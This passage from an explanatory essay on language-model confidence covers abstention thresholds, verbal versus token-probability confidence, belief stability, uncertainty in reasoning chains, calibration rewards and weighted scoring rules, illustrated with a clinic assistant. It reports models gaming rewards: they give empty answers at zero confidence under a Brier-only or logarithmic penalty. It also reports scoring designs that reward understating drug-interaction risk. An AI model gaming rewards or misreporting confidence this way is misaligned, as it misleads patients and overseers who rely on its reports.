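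Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. But the margin they used to find the direction and the shift behind the 67% both include the probability of the abstain option itself. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to pick that option, and strengthening that inclination would also produce more abstention. The experiment clearly shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer.

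In the last phase the researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than *T*% confident, with *T* running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All the models abstained more when *T* was higher and when their confidence in the first phase had been lower. But they didn't apply the thresholds they were given. If a model with 80% confidence had followed the instruction exactly, it would always have answered when *T* was below 80 and always abstained when *T* was above 80. The third and fourth columns of this table give abstention rates calculated from the researchers' fitted curves.

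| Model | *T* at which a model with 80% confidence is as likely to abstain as to answer | Abstention at 80% confidence, *T* = 0 | Abstention at 80% confidence, *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient model | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 18% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 4% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 13% | 65% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. Under a threshold of 80, it was as likely to answer as to abstain only when its confidence was about 99%. The threshold had much less effect on DeepSeek than it should have, although DeepSeek's figure in the second column is close to what the instruction required. It would still answer about a third of the time when told to answer only if more than 100% confident, which is impossible. Gemma followed the threshold most closely, but only after its prompt was changed. It had hardly reacted to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers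 tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at *T* = 100.

In decision theory, a credence is a state that combines with an agent's utilities to determine what the agent does. A model's confidence in one task played a similar role in the experiment. It predicted the model's choices in another task, and telling the model how much confidence to require changed those choices without removing the influence of confidence. Stating a penalty for wrong answers would be a harder test, since the model would have to work out the threshold itself. If the clinic told its assistant to refer patients to staff whenever its credence about a drug was below 0.995, the clinic could expect more referrals, but it couldn't expect the assistant to use exactly 0.995 as its cutoff.

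### Confidence in the answer, or readiness to commit to it?

In those experiments, verbal confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models, but adding it to token probability improved predictions of abstention. Dharshan Kumaran, the first author, followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

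In the new design, a model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and either abstained or committed to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see. Kumaran used AUROC to measure separately how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

He tested four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of questions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, verbal confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight. Four reasoning models, tested on four sets of questions, showed the same pattern for verbal confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

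This gap alone doesn't show that verbal confidence is about anything other than truth. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might commit to an answer exactly when their credence is above 0.7. Their credence would predict their commitments perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it couldn't predict correctness perfectly, since three in ten of the answers they hold at 0.7 would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from verbal confidence whatever token probability could account for, and tested what was left. For example, a model might give two answers a token probability of 0.7 each, while its verbal confidence is 90% for the first and 60% for the second. If the extra confidence reflects extra evidence, the first answer should be right more often. The table shows the median results for the eight combinations without reasoning.

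| Reading | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for commitment or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, without the part it shares with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part it shares with verbal confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The extra verbal confidence was almost unrelated to correctness, but it still predicted whether the model would commit. In some combinations, answers with more of it were slightly less likely to be correct. Token probability is only a proxy for the model's evidence, and it is a worse proxy in reasoning models, where verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison. The conclusion is therefore better supported for models that answer immediately.

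Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. When he pushed the activations in the direction of low verbal confidence, after removing the part of that direction shared with token probability, Gemma 4 abstained more often. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

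The state that the probe detected was close to all-or-nothing. Gemma 4's answers fell into two groups with few in between, and the smaller group contained 15.7% of them, nearly the same as the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. That looks more like full belief and its absence than like a scale of credences. But the probe was trained to separate those two groups, which can make the division look sharper than it is. Committing to an answer also isn't the same as believing it. In Bratman's terms, a model might merely accept an answer in order to reply.

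These results change what a stated confidence of 95% means. Willingness to act on a claim depends on both credence and utilities, so a careful doctor and a careless one may have the same credence in a diagnosis but differ in how ready they are to announce it. A number that tracks readiness to commit therefore mixes credence with utilities. If the clinic's assistant says it is 95% sure that two drugs are safe together, it may be reporting its readiness to give that answer. Using 0.95 to calculate expected utility would then be a mistake, because the calculation requires a credence that doesn't already include an attitude to risk.

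### How stable are a model's beliefs?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, approach full belief more directly. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, and yet also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its opinion about Oslo is then more fragile. Leitgeb's stability theory would ask whether a belief survives every claim that the model doesn't reject. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree:

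stability of a belief = the share of the other claims the model doesn't disbelieve on which the belief's probability, given that claim, stays above the threshold

They trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, based on a model's activations. They counted a statement as a belief if the probe assigned "true" the highest probability of the three, and as suspension of judgment if it assigned "neither" the highest. They set the threshold for belief at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements counted as beliefs. They estimated the probability of one claim given another by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

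They did this for 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. How strongly a model supported a claim accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affected behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model about each belief, then disagreed with its answer three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 0.01 and 0.03 on the probability scale. Once the researchers allowed for chance, only 11 of the 36 differences were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below.

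The measure doesn't yet show that models have full beliefs. The researchers classify a statement as a belief based on which of the probe's three probabilities is highest, so a statement can qualify with a probability not far above one third. That is much weaker than treating it as true in one's reasoning. Most of the claims they condition on are also irrelevant to the belief being tested. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's opinion about Oslo, so where it does, low stability is a sign that irrelevant information is affecting the model's output. In Leitgeb's theory, by contrast, a belief is unstable because some possible evidence would count against it.

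In the same data, no model had exactly coherent probabilities for more than 0.21% of the pairs of claims in any subject. The corrections needed to make them coherent were usually modest, with medians of 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities and 5.2 for drugs. A 5-point correction could still matter for a clinic's assistant, since it is the difference between a probability of 0.95 and certainty.

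### The sense of "credence" that matters for the clinic

A grader can score a number read from a model whether or not the number corresponds to a mental state, so Keeling and Street's doubts don't affect the scoring. But whether a model acts on its confidence concerns a state inside it. Such a state can count as a credence for this purpose if it responds to evidence about the claim and affects what the model does, even if nobody knows whether the model has a mind or whether coherence norms apply to it. In models that answer at once, token probability measures this state imperfectly. Verbal confidence measures something that affects behaviour but responds less to the evidence. Testing one measure therefore doesn't validate the other, and a designer who has checked the calibration of an assistant's token probabilities still doesn't know how reliable its stated percentages are.

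Showing that a model has full beliefs would require a different kind of evidence. A model that fully believed the clinic opens at eight would use that claim as a premise several steps later, without allowing for the chance that it is false. Experiments in which a model gives one answer and then commits or abstains can't show whether a model does this.

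## Does uncertainty survive a model's step-by-step reasoning?

A language model that reasons step by step uses its own sentences as premises. It writes one token at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Suppose the clinic's assistant is planning a blood test and writes "Tomorrow isn't a public holiday." It may have given this sentence a probability of 0.99 or only 0.55, but the text is the same either way and doesn't include the probability. The assistant then builds on that sentence when it writes "So the clinic opens at eight." A written step therefore works much like a full belief with no credence attached.

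The match isn't exact, because the model can write "probably" or go back and correct itself. Its activations from the earlier step also stay available while it writes later steps, so they could carry some of the doubt even if the text doesn't show it.

A single chain of reasoning can leave out much of a model's uncertainty. Suppose the assistant would write in 70% of its chains that tomorrow isn't a holiday, and in the other 30% that it is. As before, its credence in an eight o'clock opening is 0.97 without a holiday and 0.01 with one. The probability of eight o'clock over all its chains is then 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.68. But someone who reads only one of the no-holiday chains sees a final step with a probability of 0.97.

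*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides a step's uncertainty into the step's own part and a part inherited from earlier steps. The paper mostly measures uncertainty by entropy, but the division also works for variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a yes-or-no claim. In the example, the total variance is about 0.217. Once the first sentence is written, 0.023 remains on average. The other 0.194, or 89%, is inherited, and examining the last step alone can't reveal it.

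### Keeping the doubt, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to run the reasoning many times and count the answers. A hundred chains would give eight o'clock about 68 times, but would take a hundred times as much computation as one. Trying every possible chain would take far more, since ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 chains. Duan and colleagues instead take several samples at each step and continue from only one of them, so a five-step chain with ten samples per step needs 50 samples. They repeat this for several chains. In tests on models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, their method beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3 to 11 points of AUROC.

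*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming. The two that did best overall both score how well sampled answers agree. The paper rates the computation they need as medium, more than reading token probabilities from one answer but less than training several models. However, sampled answers can agree and still be wrong. If the assistant has learned the wrong opening time, every chain may repeat it, just as ten premises from one mistaken leaflet are all false.

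Another remedy is to use an explicit probabilistic model. The assistant could translate the question into a small Bayesian network and have an ordinary program do the arithmetic. Given the figures 0.3, 0.97 and 0.01, the program returns 0.68 without ever treating "isn't a holiday" as certain. The calculation takes little compute for a small network, but writing the network is harder. It has to include every claim that matters, and if the language model supplies the probabilities, any mistakes in them will affect the result. The method works better for questions about holidays and floods than for a mathematical derivation, where the doubt is mostly about whether the language model has reasoned correctly.

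The remedy that takes the least compute is to have the model state its confidence after each step, which adds only a few tokens. Later steps can then use that number because it is in the text. But this helps only if the model states lower confidence when it has made a mistake.

### Does stated confidence fall when a step goes wrong?

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models made eight attempts at each of a set of school and competition mathematics problems. After every step they stated, as percentages, their confidence that the step, "taken on its own", was correct and their confidence that all the steps so far were correct. Theron called the second figure "on-track".

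A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked for the first error in each solution. It was given the correct solution but not the stated percentages. On 100 faulty solutions from an existing test set, it identified the exact step in 85. Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 2,017 solutions with an error and 1,821 without.

The table gives averages at the first error. The fourth column can be calculated from the second and third. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

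| Model | On-track confidence | Excess over the product of the step confidences | Product of the step confidences | AUROC, step confidence | AUROC, on-track confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 9.20 points | 85.9% | 0.536 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 1.68 points | 95.5% | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.63 points | 98.6% | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.72 points | 99.2% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

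Theron concludes that the models don't accumulate uncertainty from step to step, and that the on-track figure merely repeats their confidence in the latest step. The two figures differed on average by less than half a point in every model. But the comparison with the product supports the conclusion only for Qwen, and even there some doubt remains.

Multiplying the step confidences gives the right on-track confidence if each one assumes that the earlier steps are correct, or if the steps are independent. The prompt asked about each step on its own, so neither condition is guaranteed. If its steps tend to be right or wrong together, a coherent reasoner could state an on-track confidence as high as its lowest step confidence. Steps seem unlikely to be linked in this way in a long calculation, where a model can make a mistake at any point, so Qwen's excess of 9 points probably reflects a failure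 to compound the step confidences.

The other three models expressed almost no uncertainty at each step, so there was little to compound. If Phi-4 had multiplied its step confidences perfectly, it would have stated 99.2% instead of 99.9%. Because its step confidences were too high to begin with, this small gap doesn't show whether it compounds uncertainty.

The error-finding results are better evidence that the percentages are of little use. For the AUROCs in the table, Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, because every step from the first error onwards was counted as off track, which made later steps more likely to be faulty. Without this adjustment, ignoring the percentages and trusting later steps less would have given an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Llama's on-track confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its first errors, against 4.1% of comparable sound steps.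 In the other models, it fell that much at fewer than 2% of first errors.

Theron also tested the effect of putting the doubt into the text. He cut solutions off just after the first error, wrote in both percentages himself, and let the model continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 10.6% to 20.8% in Llama and from 2.0% to 24.5% in Phi-4. The gains in Qwen and Mistral were 6.3 and 3.7 points. These models can therefore use a written doubt, but they also react to an unwarranted one. After a sound step, the same change lowered Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%.

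A separate checker that flagged suspicious steps in this way would improve results overall only if enough of its flags were correct. For Llama, a correct flag gains 10.2 points and a false one loses 13.0, so more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the flags would have to be correct. The threshold is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. These thresholds follow the same formula as the threshold for belief, *W*/(*R* + *W*), where *W* is the harm of a false flag and *R* is the benefit of a correct one.

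Theron's results may not hold for much larger models or for models trained specifically to reason. They also concern only the numbers the models wrote, and a model's uncertainty might show up in some other way.

### Doubt in the token probabilities

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, looked for uncertainty in the probabilities behind the text. They took three measurements at every token of a reasoning chain. The first was the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The second was *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model chose. The third was how strongly small changes to the model's parameters would alter *p*. They made the same three measurements for the answer the model would eventually give.

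This produces six curves per chain. Grünefeld and colleagues summarised each curve with five numbers: its average level early, midway and late in the chain, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer was right.

For five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on school mathematics problems. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80, so a system could abandon a doubtful chain early and start again. Results varied much more on a set of logic puzzles, where the AUROC was 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B but between 0.52 and 0.67 for the other four models.

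Reasoning chains that led to wrong answers generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and that uncertainty fell less as they went on. (In their discussion, Grünefeld and colleagues describe the fall as steeper in incorrect chains, which contradicts their abstract and detailed results.) By the third measure, however, the models were less uncertain about their wrong final answers than about their right ones, so low uncertainty on one measure doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

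In one example, Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one die result was than another. It correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25%, then considered whether "how much more likely" meant the difference or the ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200%, but the expected answer was 25%. In the sentence where it made that choice, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. It didn't reconsider the choice in the rest of the chain. The peak is easy to interpret afterwards, but the same chain had many other peaks, and not all of them marked errors.

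Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier predicted the model's wrong answers in school mathematics with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with only 0.55 for the lowest on-track percentage in a solution in Theron's experiment. The choice of problems probably explains part of this gap. Theron kept only problems on which a model's results were mixed, while Grünefeld and colleagues also included easy and very hard ones, and a classifier can score well partly by recognising hard problems. Still, the token probabilities seem to contain information about errors that the stated percentages leave out. Using this information requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of marked answers for training the classifier.

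### Rewarding only right answers

Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets a reward of 0. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to express doubt.

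Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a remedy called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

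At 0.9 confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 confidence scores −0.01.

Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is *p*. The expected reward is *p* minus the expected Brier penalty, which is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², as for any stated probability. This simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, and that expected reward is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

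Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer certain to be wrong and negative for any uncertain one. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

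A logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem even with the reward for correctness. An honest model's expected score is then *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which at first falls as *p* rises from zero.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
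| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whose chance of being right is below about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold, but no finite reward would bring it to 0.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial task in which a model saw at most five draws and had to guess which of five options would come up next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer and a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, it made real guesses and got 34.4% right. This problem didn't appear on ordinary questions, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier penalty.

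### What RLCR achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of the training questions they had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

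| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary training of this kind hurts calibration. It did on the six other datasets, but on HotpotQA the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model's accuracy moved closer to its confidence. The trained model in effect treated every answer as a full belief. Almost all its stated confidences lay between 0.9 and 1, and their AUROC was 0.50, so they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its results were very close to those of a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and gets 63% of them right, which would have a calibration error of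 exactly 0.37.

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Its AUROC was 0.69 and its Brier score was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.24, so RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On the six other datasets, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21. When the researchers sampled several conflicting answers to the same question from these datasets, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

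In a second experiment with mathematics problems, RLCR was about as accurate as correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects it was slightly less accurate, at 50.9% against 52.5%.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward rather than the written analysis of doubts. When Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When they had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

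They also tried giving a model a reward of 0.5 for saying that it didn't know. This teaches the model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above one half. When they later made this model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31.

The same researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B, with almost no change in accuracy. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are a weak guide to how much a leading model would gain.

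Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, give a reason for caution about the Brier penalty itself. They kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers fixed and trained only its stated uncertainty. Training with the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error on trivia and search questions from 0.42 to 0.16, but the error stayed at about 0.33 on school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. Because the experiment didn't reward correctness, it doesn't test RLCR as a whole.

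Their own method did better, with errors of 0.07 and 0.03. It samples several answers to each training question, measures how much their meanings vary, and uses a set of answers marked right or wrong to convert that measurement into a probability of being wrong. The model gets a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty is to this probability. The reward uses the absolute difference between the two, which doesn't encourage false certainty here because the target is a probability rather than a truth value. The sampling happens only during training, and the finished model needs just one pass to state its uncertainty.

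Both methods attach one number to the final answer. If the clinic's assistant gave a ten-step plan a confidence of 0.6, staff would know to check the plan but not which step was doubtful.

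## Can accuracy in important claims count for more?

The Brier penalty in RLCR is the same for a wrong answer about a film as for a wrong answer about a medicine. A system graded this way can greatly improve its total score without correcting its most serious mistakes.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has a credence of 0.9 in each of 10,000 true claims about opening times across the country, and also 0.9 in one false claim, that two drugs are safe together. Its developers can make only one of two repairs. The first raises the credence in every opening time to 1, so each Brier penalty falls from 0.01 to 0 and the total falls by 100. The second lowers the credence in the drug claim from 0.9 to 0.1, so its penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.01 and the total falls by 0.80. The first repair reduces the total more unless the drug claim has at least 100/0.80 = 125 times the weight of each opening time.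 With 20,000 opening times, it would need at least 250 times the weight.

### Are some truths not worth having?

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem about populations. If every life that is barely worth living adds some value to the world, then a large enough population of such lives is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Accuracy* (Talbot, 2019) discusses a version for credences, which Jennifer Carr pointed out in 2015. One person is almost certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. Another has only faint hunches about whether there is a particle at various arbitrary places and times, each with a credence slightly closer to the truth than 0.5. If the value of accuracy simply adds up, then with enough hunches the second person's credences are better than the first person's.

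Suppose the value of a credence is 0.25 minus its Brier penalty, so that a credence of 0.5 is worth nothing. Certainty in a piece of wisdom is then worth 0.25. A hunch, meaning a credence of 0.501 in a truth, is worth about 0.001, so 251 hunches are enough to outweigh the wisdom. Talbot thinks it is obviously wrong to rank the hunches higher. If a measure does so, he argues, what it measures isn't worth having, and showing that a rule of rationality produces more of it doesn't justify the rule.

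Talbot rejects several ways of changing the sum. If the values are averaged, someone who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions does as well as someone who knows everything. If credences in truths have positive value only above some high level, such as 0.9, and negative value below it, then adding enough credences of 0.89 in truths would be worse than adding complete certainty in a falsehood. If each credence counts for less the more opinions a person has, adding a fairly accurate opinion can make the whole collection worse.

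His own solution is that some claims are boring. Accuracy about the number of dust motes on a desk has either no value or so little that no amount of it adds up to the value of one accurate credence in an interesting claim. Treanor, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, describes a popular argument that starts from a similar idea. On this argument, an inquirer who could learn either the distance between two grains of sand or how stars form would choose to learn how stars form, so inquiry must aim at significant truth and not just at truth. Treanor remarks that people usually give this argument only in rough outline, because it seems so obviously sound.

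Opening times aren't boring in Talbot's sense, since each one matters a little to somebody. A repair that saved 10,000 patients from waiting outside a locked door might well be worth more than correcting one mistake about drugs. So a clinic needs finite weights and must accept that enough routine claims will outweigh a grave one. Talbot's view is more useful for claims that no patient will ever ask about, such as the number of ceiling tiles in the waiting room. The grader can leave those out.

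### A fixed weight for each claim

The weighted Brier score multiplies each squared error by a positive number λ that represents the importance of the claim:

weighted Brier score = the sum over all claims of λ(*x* − *y*)²

Here *x* is the stated probability and *y* is the truth value. If the weights are fixed, the score is still strictly proper. Multiplying a claim's expected Brier penalty by λ doesn't move its lowest point, which is at the reasoner's actual credence. Each report appears in only one term of the sum, so the reasoner can minimise the terms separately and does best by stating its actual credence in every claim.

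A heavy weight therefore gives the assistant no reason to be more cautious about drugs. If its credence that two drugs are safe together is 0.95, it should report 0.95 whether the weight is 1 or 125. The weight does change how a grader ranks different systems. Suppose two assistants answer 100 routine questions and 10 questions about drugs.

| Assistant | Average Brier score, routine | Average Brier score, drugs | Total with equal weights | Total with drugs weighted 10 |
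|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 8 | 35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11 | 20 |

Assistant A wins if the weight on drugs is below 2.5, and B wins if it is above. Training a model on the weighted score also gives mistakes about drugs more influence on what the model learns. This can make the model's credences about drugs more accurate, but the weight doesn't change what the model should report once it has those credences.

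Heavy weights also make the result depend on a few answers. If an assistant answers 10,000 routine questions and 10 grave ones, and each grave question has 1,000 times the weight of a routine one, the grave questions make up half the total weight. If the penalties are independent and have equal variance, the weighted average is about as uncertain as an unweighted average over 40 questions. A clinic that wants a reliable result for grave claims therefore needs to include more questions about them as well as give them more weight.

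### When importance depends on the facts

So far, each weight has depended only on the claim itself. But Levinstein (2019), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that how much a claim matters often depends on what else is true. One of Levinstein's examples is Lyndon Johnson, who nearly lost his second campaign for the US Senate. He won and later became president, so accurate opinions about his early life are worth having. If he had lost, few people would need a detailed account of his life. The same accurate opinion would then be less valuable, so it seems that its weight should differ too.

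In the clinic, let X be the claim that two drugs interact and Y the claim that the patient takes both. Accuracy about X matters ten times as much if Y is true. The assistant reports a probability for X while uncertain about Y, but the grader will know whether Y is true when marking the report. The assistant has the following credences, perhaps because doctors seldom prescribe interacting drugs together.

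| Case | Credence | Weight on X | Credence × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs interact, patient takes both | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Drugs interact, patient doesn't take both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Drugs don't interact, patient takes both | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Drugs don't interact, patient doesn't take both | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The assistant's credence in X is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If it reports *x*, it expects a weighted penalty of

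1.4(1 − *x*)² + 4.1*x*²

which is lowest at *x* = 1.4/5.5, or about 0.25. Reporting 0.25 has an expected penalty of 1.04, while the honest report of 0.5 has one of 1.375. So a weight that the designers added to make the assistant more careful about interactions rewards it for halving the stated risk.

The best report moves towards the credence the assistant would have if the question turned out to matter. The assistant's credence that the drugs interact (X) is 0.2 given that the patient takes both (Y), and 0.8 given that the patient doesn't. The larger the weight on Y, the closer the best report comes to 0.2. If the assistant thought X and Y were independent, it would have no reason to misreport, since learning Y wouldn't change its credence in X. But a proper score has to reward honesty whatever the reasoner's credences, and the designers can't assume independence.

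Could a different formula avoid the problem? Levinstein proves that none can if the score meets four conditions.

- It is *additive*, meaning that the total is the sum of the scores for individual claims.
- It is *differentiable*, meaning that the score changes smoothly as a credence changes.
- It is *truth-directed*, meaning that moving some credences closer to the truth, and none further away, always improves the score.
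- It *recognises contingent importance*, meaning that the weight on some claim differs between two possible cases in which the claim has the same truth value.

No score of this kind is proper. The proof shifts a little probability between two such cases. If the credence in "interact, takes both" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, and the credence in "interact, doesn't take both" falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the credence in X is still 0.5. An honest assistant would therefore make the same report as before, but the report that minimizes the weighted penalty is now 2.3/6.4, or about 0.36. Since the best-scoring report differs between two reasoners with the same credence in X, the score can't reward both for honesty. The same argument works for any smooth formula in place of the squared error.

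Talbot's boring claims cause a similar problem for the accuracy argument that credences should obey the probability rules. Let A be the claim that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, and B the claim that either A is true or a certain spot contains a particle. Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B are incoherent, since A entails B. If both claims count equally, credences of 0.55 in each have a lower Brier score in every case. But if A is true and B is too boring to count, only the credence in A matters, and the incoherent reasoner does better, with a penalty of 0.09 against 0.20. Talbot proves that if B can be boring while A is interesting, whether A is true or false, no coherent pair of credences beats the incoherent pair in every case. Fixed positive weights don't cause this problem.

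### Ways around the theorem

Levinstein considers two ways out for philosophers who want to measure all epistemic value with a proper score. They could deny that importance varies with the facts, but he finds this implausible. Knowing how certain particles interact is worthwhile because those particles exist. They could also give up additivity. Levinstein objects that nobody has shown that a non-additive score would do everything they need, and that the value of a single opinion doesn't seem to depend on what else the person thinks. Being certain that Johnson was born in Texas is worth more in a world where he became president, whatever the person's other opinions are.

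Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, offers a third way. Janda accepts Levinstein's proof but notes that it starts from a score that is already proper and then multiplies it by varying weights. Janda instead calculates how far the weights would shift the best report and corrects for that shift. In the clinic example, Janda's rule would score a report of 0.5 as if it were 0.25, keep 0 and 1 fixed, and rescale the values in between to fit. An assistant with the credences in the table would then do best to report 0.5.

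However, the size of the correction depends on the assistant's credences in all four cases, and a grader who already knew these wouldn't need to ask for a report. Suppose the grader keeps the same correction, but the assistant has the credences from the variation above, with 0.2 and 0.3 in the two cases where the drugs interact. Its credence in X is again 0.5, but it now does best by reporting 0.57. So Janda's construction may help to describe what accuracy is worth to a particular reasoner, but a clinic can't use it to get honest reports from an assistant whose credences it doesn't know.

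A simpler remedy is to fix the weight before anyone knows the truth. If the patient's record shows both drugs, the grader sets the weight at 10 and tells the assistant about the record. The assistant's credence in X becomes 0.2, and because the weight is 10 in every remaining case, the best report is also 0.2. If nobody knows what the patient takes, the grader can use the expected weight, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and keep it even after finding out. The best report is then 0.5. This gives the clinic a score that rewards honesty, but it doesn't refute Levinstein, since the weight no longer matches how important the claim turned out to be.

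But the weight must not depend on what the assistant reports. If the assistant's own estimate of Y set the weight, the assistant could lower its expected penalty by claiming that the patient almost certainly doesn't take both drugs, which would cut the weight from 5.5 to about 1.

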